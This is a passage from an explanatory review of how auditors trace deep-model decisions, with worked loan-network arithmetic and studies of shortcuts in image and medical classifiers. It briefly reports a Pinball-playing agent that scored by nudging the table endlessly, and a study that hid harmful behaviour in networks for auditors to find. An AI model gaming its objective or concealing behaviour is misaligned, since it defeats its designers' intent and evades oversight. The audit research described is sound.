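# Auditing Deep Models by Tracing Their Decisions: What Explanation Methods Reveal About Errors and Bias

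## Layered models, audits and explanation methods

A deep model is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Banks use such models to evaluate loans, hospitals to help diagnose disease and police agencies to recover evidence from images, according to Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022) in *Explainable Deep Learning*. The usual check on a deep model is its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right, which depends only on its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that two models can agree on every test case even though one relies on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on features that merely happen to go with the right answer in the test data.

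Explanation methods are meant to tell such models apart. They are procedures for identifying which inputs, internal parts or training data led a model to an output, and the account they produce is a trace of the decision. A trace is faithful when it matches what the model computes. An unfaithful trace can sound as reasonable as a faithful one, and Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

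### Layers, weights and activations

Each unit in a deep model computes a weighted sum: it multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. A non-linear function then transforms the result, commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is defined as ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Without a non-linear function, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. ReLU also lets a unit be active for some inputs and output zero for others, so the same input feature can strongly affect the result in one case and have no effect in another.

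Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples, and the weights normally stay fixed after that. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces while the model processes an input, and they change with every input. A forward pass is one complete run of the arithmetic, from input to output.

A person can explain a decision tree's output by following its branches. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) observe in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that the same approach fails for deep networks, which commonly have millions of learned numbers whose combined effect nobody can predict in advance. Anyone who holds the weights can inspect every step of a forward pass, but the arithmetic is not in a form that a person can follow.

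Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude use a layered design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In a simple network each layer's output replaces its input. In a transformer each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name "residual stream" for this running vector to that fact. The description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their results back to it. At any depth, then,

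running vector = starting vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far.

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 such layers, and in large models the vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer writes into it unless a later layer removes it. An auditor can use the sum to split the final vector into one contribution per component, setting aside a rescaling step that analysts usually fold into the neighbouring weights. This split is of limited use by itself. Each component worked on a vector that already contained the outputs of earlier components, so the size of a contribution does not show where it came from.

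### A loan-scoring network

A network small enough to work through by hand shows the difficulty. It takes three inputs about a loan applicant: income, debt, and a district code that is either 0 or 1. Income and debt are in the same arbitrary unit. Two hidden units, h1 and h2, lie between the inputs and the score:

h1 = ReLU(income − debt)

h2 = ReLU(3·district − income + 1)

score = 2·h1 − 3·h2

The bank refuses any applicant whose score is below 2. The MLP in the original transformer has the same form (weighted sums, ReLU, then weighted sums again), but with thousands of units instead of two.

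Suppose an applicant has income 3, debt 1 and district 1. The sum for h1 is 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and h1 = 2. The sum for h2 is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so h2 = 1. The score is 2·2 − 3·1 = 1, and the bank refuses the loan.

The applicant's debt lowered h1, the income entered both hidden units, and the district entered h2. A loan officer could truthfully tell the applicant that all three figures went into the score, but that would not explain which of them led to the refusal, or what it means to single out one input when they act together. The hidden units also have no labels. One might call h1 "money left over", but h2 mixes district with income, and no everyday word fits it. Each explanation method offers a way to trace the refusal to the inputs, and the results may differ.

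### Errors, shortcuts and biases

Government economists developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, as Bandy (2021) recounts in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of 62 audits of public algorithms. For AI systems, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define an audit as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for the companies that build the most capable models, defines an audit more narrowly, as rigorous work by third parties with deep access to non-public information. These auditors must measure a developer's systems against standards and verify the developer's claims. Most of the audits Bandy reviewed would not meet this definition because they tested public systems from the outside.

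An error is a wrong output, such as the refusal of a loan applicant who would have repaid. Bandy calls this misjudgement and counts seven audits that focused on it. Auditors find errors by comparing outputs with the truth, which doesn't require an explanation method, though a trace may help locate the cause. In lending this comparison is difficult because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

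A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Researchers often call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), from a group centred on TU Darmstadt, defines the idea formally. It divides the input features into those relevant to the intended task and the rest. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the answer is spurious, however strong, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation.

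The group's running example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often, so a model can score well by classifying the background, but it then fails on a landbird photographed in front of a lake. That correlation exists in the world. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph happens to carry a photographer's signature. Training excludes neither kind, because it rewards matching the labels regardless of how the model reaches them. If the background is easier to learn than the shape of a beak, or less noisy, the model tends to learn the background.

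Under this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task had been to identify habitats, the background would have been the relevant feature and the bird the shortcut. No audit procedure can therefore find a shortcut by examining the model alone, because a person has to decide what counts as a valid reason.

Accuracy is least informative when a model relies on a shortcut, because its outputs are still right. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines PubMedCLIP, a medical image model that correctly represented pairs of images from COVID-positive patients as similar. An explanation method attributed the similarity to text-like annotations in both images.

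In an audit, a bias is a systematic disadvantage to people of a particular race, sex, age or other group. Bandy avoids the word where possible because statisticians, psychologists and machine-learning engineers all use it to mean other things, and writes "discrimination" for cases where an algorithm treats or affects groups differently. Twenty-one of the 62 audits looked for discrimination. Some biases consist of higher error rates for some groups than for others. In one audit that Bandy describes, the Face++ face-analysis system had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

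Other biases do not reduce accuracy. If past discrimination left the residents of a district poorer, the district may predict default quite well, and a model that uses it will look more accurate on the bank's records than one that does not. The Darmstadt group sees little technical difference between this case and a shortcut, because both are correlations in the data that people do not want the model to reflect, though for different reasons. The example network has no input for ethnicity, but its district code could still be a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute. Whether it is one depends on who lives in the district, and the weights contain no information about that.

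### What an auditor can see and change

Casper and colleagues sort audits by the auditor's level of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which for the loan network means sending in applications and collecting the scores or refusals. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to retrain the model, so the auditor could read h1 and h2 directly. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing some activations or output probabilities. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. An auditor would need information of this kind, or a census, to learn whether the district is a proxy.

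Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because queries give concrete evidence about the system under audit, work on any design, and produce results that match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor's choice of queries shapes the findings. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on just those cases. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the 2024 paper sets a minimum for audits in general, while Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is too low for a rigorous audit.

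Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why an applicant got a score of 1. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance how the district affects scores across all applicants. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator who suspects discrimination needs a global one. An auditor can build a global picture from many local explanations, but a single one may mislead about other cases, because ReLU units switch on and off from case to case. In their 2018 chapter, Ras and colleagues judge global explanations less faithful than local ones, because a rule that covers every input has to approximate more.

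Auditors need interventions to tell whether a correlation inside a model is causal. Suppose an auditor runs a thousand applications through the loan network and finds that h2 tends to be high when the bank refuses. h2 may drive the refusals, or it may only rise and fall with something else that does. To find out, the auditor can change an input or an activation, leave everything else as it was, and measure what happens to the output. Barez and colleagues require what they call mechanistic work to engage with the model's internals and support its causal claims with interventions. They apply this test to probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect some piece of information in a model's activations. A probe may show that the information is present, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

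Intervening on a model provides evidence only about the model. Changing the district code from 1 to 0 shows how the network uses the code, but finding out whether living in that district makes people less likely to repay would require different data.

### Four approaches and their disagreements

Researchers who trace decisions back to inputs give each input an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Those who study the model's internal parts follow activations from layer to layer and intervene on them, and some of their newer methods translate activations into words. Others prefer to start by testing behaviour. They vary the inputs systematically and examine the model's internals only when the results give them a reason to. A fourth group would instead build models whose computation people can read directly, for example by requiring every decision to be computed from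 concepts that humans have named in advance.

These groups disagree about whether a trace of an ordinary deep model is faithful, and about what would prove it. They also disagree about whether explanations lead people to faults they did not already suspect or mainly confirm suspected ones. Language models can answer questions about their own conduct, which raises the question of whether internal tools find anything that patient questioning would miss. The value of explanations for addressing bias is also disputed. Ras and colleagues concluded in 2018 that explanation methods could hardly address biased datasets or suspicions of unfair outcomes, although those are among the main reasons people ask for explanations. An auditor who has found the part of a model responsible for a fault may still not know what in the training produced it, or whether changing that part will remove the fault.

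## The case for tracing a decision back to its inputs

Wojciech Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller and Sebastian Lapuschkin, who developed several explanation methods, hold that auditors can use attribution, but not accuracy, to tell a sound strategy from a shortcut. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out that test sets are often small and unrepresentative. Attribution also gives auditors a score for each input to check. For example, a radiologist who knows that pneumonia shows in the lungs will notice if the lettering in the corner of an X-ray gets the highest score.

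Attributions can also help when nobody knows in advance what the right reasons are. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention a classifier that locates splice sites in genes. Its attributions showed which DNA patterns had decided each case, which gave biologists something to investigate. They do not present attribution as a complete explanation, which would have to extract the whole causal chain from input to output. No method could do that in 2019. Scoring the inputs is a reduced substitute, but the auditor does not have to work out what any individual unit inside the model does.

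### Gradients and relevance propagation

Many attribution methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes it by working backwards from the output, as it does during training. For the refused loan applicant (income 3, debt 1, district 1) both hidden units are active, so near this applicant the network reduces to a single weighted sum:

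score = 2·(income − debt) − 3·(3·district − income + 1) = 5·income − 2·debt − 9·district − 3

The gradients are the multipliers 5, −2 and −9. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that gradients describe how the score would vary, whereas an explanation should account for the score the applicant actually got. A simple remedy, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the value of its input:

attribution of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

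Here f is the model's output and xᵢ is the value of input i. Income gets 5·3 = +15, debt gets −2·1 = −2, and district gets −9·1 = −9. The constant inside h2 accounts for the remaining −3, and the four numbers add up to the score of 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the Berlin group's own method, treats the output as a quantity to divide up. It passes this "relevance" back one layer at a time, and each unit splits its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, give the basic rule:

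Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight connecting it to unit j. Because each unit passes on exactly what it received, the total relevance is the same in every layer, so the relevances of the inputs sum to the output. Researchers call this conservation.

In the loan network, h1 contributed 2·2 = 4 to the score and h2 contributed −3·1 = −3, so those are their relevances. The value of h1 is 2, made up of 3 from income and −1 from debt. Income therefore gets 3/2 of the 4, which is +6, and debt gets −1/2 of it, which is −2. The value of h2 is 1, made up of 3 from district, −3 from income and 1 from the constant. Dividing −3 in those proportions gives −9 to district, +9 to income and −3 to the constant. Income's two shares add up to +15, so the result matches gradient times input. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues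 (2025) note that the basic rule and gradient times input are equivalent for linear layers, and an active ReLU passes its value on unchanged.

The basic rule can require division by zero. This would happen for h2 if its denominator left out the constant, since 3 − 3 = 0. Practitioners therefore often use variants. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, which reduces noise but makes conservation inexact, and the γ-rule gives positive contributions more weight than negative ones.

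Conservation also fixes only the total, and many other sets of four numbers sum to 1. The applicant cannot learn from the −9 for district what would have happened in the other district. With district 0, the sum inside h2 would be 0 − 3 + 1 = −2, so h2 would be 0 and the score would be 4, enough to get the loan. The district code therefore lowered the score by 3, from 4 to 1, even though its share of the total is −9.

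### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients recovers the 3 by comparing the applicant with a reference input. The method moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The reference is x′, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input, x. The attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs, f(x) − f(x′).

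Take the same applicant with district 0 as the reference. Income and debt stay constant along the path, so their attributions are 0. With income at 3, h2 = ReLU(3·district − 2), which is inactive until the district code exceeds 2/3. The gradient for district is therefore 0 over the first two thirds of the path and −9 over the last third, which averages to −3. That is the attribution, and it equals the true change in score from 4 to 1. Gradient times input gave −9 because it applied the gradient at the applicant's own position to the whole distance from 0 to 1, including the part where h2 is inactive. (No applicant has a district code of 0.7, so the path runs through inputs that cannot occur, although both of its ends can.)

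Attributions depend on the reference the auditor chooses. To avoid relying on a single reference, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used expected gradients in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers. This method averages the results over many randomly drawn references. Integrated gradients is the special case with only one. They preferred both methods to other heatmap techniques because both are mathematically guaranteed to give attribution to important pixels and not to unimportant ones. Randomisation tests and impossibility results have since raised doubts about how much such guarantees establish.

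Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them for machine learning under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). In DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis, they count as a removal-based method, meaning one that measures how the output responds when part of the input is missing. In practice "missing" means that some substitute takes its place, such as a blurred patch of an image or the value from a reference input. The Shapley value of input i is

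φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others have their reference values. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when input i switches from its reference value to its actual value, taken over every order in which the inputs could switch.

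When only the district differs from the reference, there is only one input to switch, so the Shapley value is −3, the same as with integrated gradients. The methods can disagree when several inputs differ. Suppose the reference is a poorer applicant with income 1, debt 1 and district 0, who scores 0. If income switches first, it raises the score by 4, and the district then lowers it by 3. If the district switches first, it lowers the score by 9, and income then raises it by 10. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of +7 for income and −6 for the district. Integrated gradients gives +10 and −9, because h2 is active along the whole straight path between the two applicants.

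| Method | Reference | Income | Debt | District | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, or basic relevance rule | none | +15 | −2 | −9 | −3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, or Shapley values | same applicant, district 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | – | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | income 1, debt 1, district 0 | +10 | 0 | −9 | – | 1 |
| Shapley values | income 1, debt 1, district 0 | +7 | 0 | −6 | – | 1 |

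Each of these numbers is correct by its own definition. But an applicant who asks whether they were denied the loan because of their district needs the comparison in which only the district changes, not the −9, which measures something else.

The methods also differ in the computation and access they need. Shapley values require only the model's outputs, so an auditor with black-box access can compute them, while gradients normally require white-box access. But the number of input sets needed to calculate exact Shapley values doubles with every additional input. The loan network has eight sets, and a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. For images, auditors have to rely on samples or approximations.

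None of these scores comes with a margin of error. Bykov and colleagues addressed this by computing relevance many times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time. In one example, a network had classified a photograph as a castle, and ordinary relevance propagation gave positive scores to both the castle and a gas lamppost. Across the altered networks, the castle's relevance stayed positive but the lamppost's changed sign, so a cautious reading would leave out the lamppost. This method measures how stable an attribution is under small changes to the network, but a stable attribution could still misdescribe what the network computes.

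### Horses, pinball and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation to two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in an image as statistics. Both had excellent accuracy on categories such as "horse", "car" and "train". The researchers then drew heatmaps, which use colour to show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. The horse and rider stood out in the deep network's heatmap, but most of the relevance for the Fisher vector classifier was on a source tag in the lower left corner, a line of text naming where the photograph came from.

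About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive to horse images. People rarely look through thousands of photographs one by one, and the tags had long gone unnoticed. The researchers edited images to test whether the classifier depended on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These edits are interventions, so they give stronger evidence than the heatmap, but without the heatmap the researchers would have had little reason to try them.

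The researchers found a different kind of loophole in a network that had learned to play the Atari game Pinball at above human level. Its heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and showed almost nothing on the flippers, the paddles with which a human player hits the ball. When the researchers watched the games in which these heatmaps occurred, they saw that the agent could score without the flippers. It nudged the virtual table to move the ball over a switch four times, which activated a score multiplier, and then kept nudging so that the ball crossed a switch back and forth indefinitely. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong nudges and end the player's turn, but in the video game this strategy works well.

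The heatmaps sometimes showed a legitimate strategy rather than a trick. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the researchers followed six training runs and saw relevance shift from the ball and paddle to the corners of the field. The network was learning to dig tunnels there so that the ball would bounce behind the wall, a strategy that good human players also use.

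Experts had to read all these heatmaps one at a time, which is too slow for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups heatmaps automatically. It has four steps:

1. Compute a relevance heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps and bring them to the same shape and size, which speeds up the analysis and makes the statistics more manageable.
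3. Apply spectral clustering, a technique that groups items by how similar they are to one another.
4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces. A large gap indicates well-separated groups, which may include unusual strategies, and a person then inspects those groups.

SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one cluster, on source tags in two others (one of portrait photographs and one of landscape photographs), and on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding in the fourth. A hurdle is arguably as much a shortcut as a tag, though it would more often work outside this collection.

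SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network, the one of the two models that had seemed sound. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, because the edges were mostly sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had inspected heatmaps from all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. After SpRAy separated the cluster, they changed the padding and found that this strongly affected the network's output. The finding supports their case that attribution can reveal faults nobody suspected, although an auditor cannot determine from a set of showcases how many shortcuts the method would miss.

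### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported deep models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, at the University of Washington, noticed that many of these teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. They rebuilt a typical dataset from 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital and 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, would predict the diagnosis perfectly. For comparison, they made a second dataset from hospitals in Valencia, Spain, where both kinds of image came from the same region.

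DeGrave's team trained a model on each dataset and tested it on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two models reached 0.992 and 0.995 on images from their own datasets but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs and some simpler models showed a similar drop. The gap remained when the team counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

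The heatmaps suggested why accuracy had dropped. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted laterality markers (the letters that show which side of the patient is which), arrows from the published figures, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then tested some of these features directly. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image lowered the model's log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive patient and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the second change multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative patient to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

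DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a model in a new hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. Both of their datasets contained differences in patient positioning. Models could also recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in either dataset, which would help wherever men and women had different infection rates. Some of the models' accuracy on the external test may therefore have come from shortcuts, and the team concluded that only a minority of the models' performance reflected signs of COVID-19. Attribution can reveal shortcuts that an external test misses because they are present in both datasets, provided that someone looks at enough heatmaps and recognises the feature as irrelevant. DeGrave and colleagues note that several of the teams behind the original COVID-19 models had published only one to three heatmaps each.

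The models' errors began with the data, so better heatmaps would not have fixed them. In a news item from the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, Janizek explained that techniques for weakening such associations do not work when the association is perfect.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, was DeGrave's next audit. It examined five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. (The journal version appeared that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.) Instead of using attribution, the team trained generative models to produce counterfactuals, altered versions of a photograph that a classifier would judge differently. A heatmap can show that a mole mattered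 but not whether its colour, texture or border did, and it is poorly suited to features such as lighting that affect the whole image. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of the counterfactual images, in random order and without knowing which version the classifier had judged malignant, and recorded what differed within each pair.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. Other differences, such as hair on the surrounding skin or a pink tint across the whole photograph, had little medical basis. To check the effect of the tint, the team shifted the colours of 20,260 images. Pinker images made the classifier DeepDerm more likely to output "benign" and the app Scanoma more likely to output "malignant", which matched the dermatologists' findings. The researchers suspected that heatmaps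 would have missed most of the features they found. Their audit therefore supports tracing decisions to inputs but casts doubt on tracing them to individual pixels.

### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

These image studies are older, and recent tests of attribution on image networks have been less favourable. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, one team trained pairs of nearly indistinguishable image networks and hid a harmful behaviour in one network of each pair. Another team then had to identify the compromised network. Integrated gradients was among the methods with mixed results. Methods based on adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that alter the output, identified the right network every time, though with hints about the hidden behaviour.

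In work on language models, attribution has moved from the inputs to the model's internal parts. The usual rules for propagating relevance backward suit simple layers, but a transformer also multiplies activations by one another, for example when attention weights scale the information taken from each token. *AttnLRP* (2024) extended relevance propagation to attention layers and used it to score internal activations as well as input tokens.

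Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used relevance propagation in a tool for finding the components responsible for a behaviour. The standard technique, activation patching, replaces one activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. It requires a separate run for each component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching approximates this by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which estimates the effect of every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. This is close to gradient times input, but uses the change in an internal activation instead of the input value. As in the loan network, the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

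RelP keeps the activation difference used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. On the backward pass, it treats attention weights and the divisor that rescales each vector as constants, and where the model multiplies two quantities, it splits the relevance equally between them. The researchers tested it on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They made 100 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged and compared each approximation with full activation patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the correlation with full patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Across eight models, the gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, RelP was about as faithful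 as integrated gradients and needed less computation.

Researchers have since applied the same rules to tools that translate a model's activations into words. *R-lens* (2026) modifies one such tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in an intermediate layer affects the model's output and lists the corresponding words. The original lens produced mostly noise in early layers, plausibly because errors accumulated as the calculation moved back from the output through many layers. Using relevance rules in the backward pass made the readings clearer. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14. The smallest models showed no benefit, and the advantage grew with model size. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) adopted the same change in a further version of the lens, published in *Circuits Updates*, a bulletin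 from Anthropic's interpretability team.

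## The case for tracing a decision through the model's internal parts

Living in district 1 lowered the refused loan applicant's score by 3 points, but this figure alone does not show whether the network deducts 3 points from everyone in the district or only from some people. An auditor can find out by reading the second hidden unit, h2 = ReLU(3·district − income + 1). An applicant from district 1 with an income of 2 loses 6 points, and one with an income of 4 or more loses none, so living in the district lowers only poorer applicants' scores. Trying other incomes would also reveal this, but that is practical only because the network is so small.

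Some researchers want audits to include the intermediate steps in a model's computation. They include Chris Olah, Jack Lindsey and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, David Bau of Northeastern University, and Atticus Geiger, who work in a field called mechanistic interpretability. They think input scores identify the information a model used but not what it computed from it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared the field's aim to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read.

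An account of the intermediate steps can be as mistaken as a heatmap, so these researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervention. In Geiger's version of the test, the interchange intervention, the auditor writes down the simple procedure the model seems to follow and matches each quantity in it to an activation. The auditor then replaces one of those activations with its value from another run. The account passes if the output changes as the procedure predicts.

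### Probes and concept vectors

To build a probe, an auditor collects inputs with and without some concept, records a layer's activations for each, and fits a small classifier that separates the two sets:

probability that the concept is present = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations that researchers call a concept vector. A simpler way to get one is to take the average activations for inputs with the concept and subtract the average for inputs without it. The refused applicant's hidden units are (h1, h2) = (2, 1), and the same applicant in district 0 would have (2, 0). The difference, (0, 1), is a concept vector for the district, at least at this income.

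Been Kim and colleagues at Google used concept vectors in 2018 to measure how sensitive an output is to a concept people choose. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), takes the dot product of the concept vector and the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. In the loan network that gradient is (2, −3), so the sensitivity to the district is 0·2 + 1·(−3) = −3. TCAV then gives the share of cases in a class with positive sensitivity, such as the share of zebra images for which "more stripes" would raise the "zebra" score.

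A model may not use the information a probe detects, as Barez and colleagues point out. Suppose the loan network had a third hidden unit that copied the district code, and the score multiplied that unit by 0. A probe could read the district from the unit perfectly, but changing the unit would not alter any decision. The residual stream of a large model can also hold a lot of unused information. A probe may also detect something other than the concept it was trained to find. If every applicant from district 1 in the auditor's sample is poor, a probe for district may be detecting income. A failed probe does not show that the concept is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot separate.

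Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by adding the concept vector to the model's activations, which is called steering. Adding (0, 1) to the hidden unit values for the applicant from district 0 lowers the score from 4 to 1, so the network responds to this direction.

### Activation patching and causal mediation

Activation patching, which RelP approximates, tests one part of the model using activations the model itself produced. The auditor first runs a contrasting input, ideally one that differs from the original in a single respect, and saves the activations. The auditor then runs the original input with one saved activation swapped in, and the later layers recompute their outputs.

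The refused applicant is the original, and the same applicant in district 0 is the contrast. h2 is 1 in the original run and 0 in the contrasting run. Patching the 0 into the original run raises the score from 1 to 2·2 − 3·0 = 4, and the bank would grant the loan. h1 is 2 in both runs, so patching it leaves the score at 1. The district's entire effect on this decision therefore passes through h2.

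Causal mediation analysis gives a more general form of this reasoning. Statisticians use it to study how a cause produces its effect, for instance how much of a drug's protection against strokes comes from lowering blood pressure. Blood pressure would then be the mediator. For a model with original input x, changed input x′ and mediator M, the definitions are:

total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x)

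direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x)

Y(x) is the output for input x, and M(x) is the mediator's value for that input. A second term in the brackets is the value to which the analyst sets the mediator. Activation patching therefore measures the indirect effect. For the direct effect, the analyst changes the input but keeps the mediator at its original value. Moving the refused applicant to district 0 has a total effect of 3. With h2 as the mediator, the indirect effect is 3 and the direct effect is 0. With h1 as the mediator, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 3. A "direct" effect bypasses only the chosen mediator and may still pass through other parts of the model.

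Patching one part at a time can miss a cause when several parts are each enough to produce the result. Consider an applicant with income 4, debt 1 and district 1, for whom h1 = 3, h2 = 0 and the score is 6. To find out why this applicant got the loan and the one with income 3 did not, an auditor might patch in the poorer applicant's activations. Patching only h1, to 2, gives a score of 4, and patching only h2, to 1, gives a score of 3. Both scores are above the cut-off of 2, so an auditor who looked only at the decision might conclude that neither unit mattered. Patching both units gives a score of 1 and a refusal. Auditors may therefore need to patch groups of parts, and in both directions between the two runs.

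Jesse Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to the language model GPT-2 in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). They gave it prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and measured how much of the resulting change passed through each neuron (a single hidden unit in an MLP). They also tested attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different occupations.

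A small share of the components accounted for most of the effect, and the attention heads with the largest effects were mostly in the middle layers. Larger versions of GPT-2 tended to show larger total effects. GPT-2 is now very old, but the study showed that auditors could locate a bias inside a language model as well as measure it from outside. It did not explain what else the components involved in the bias do.

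### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts.

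A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing by rewriting a layer's activations as a few active "features", each meant to stand for one concept:

f = ReLU(W₁·a + b₁)

â = W₂·f + b₂

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

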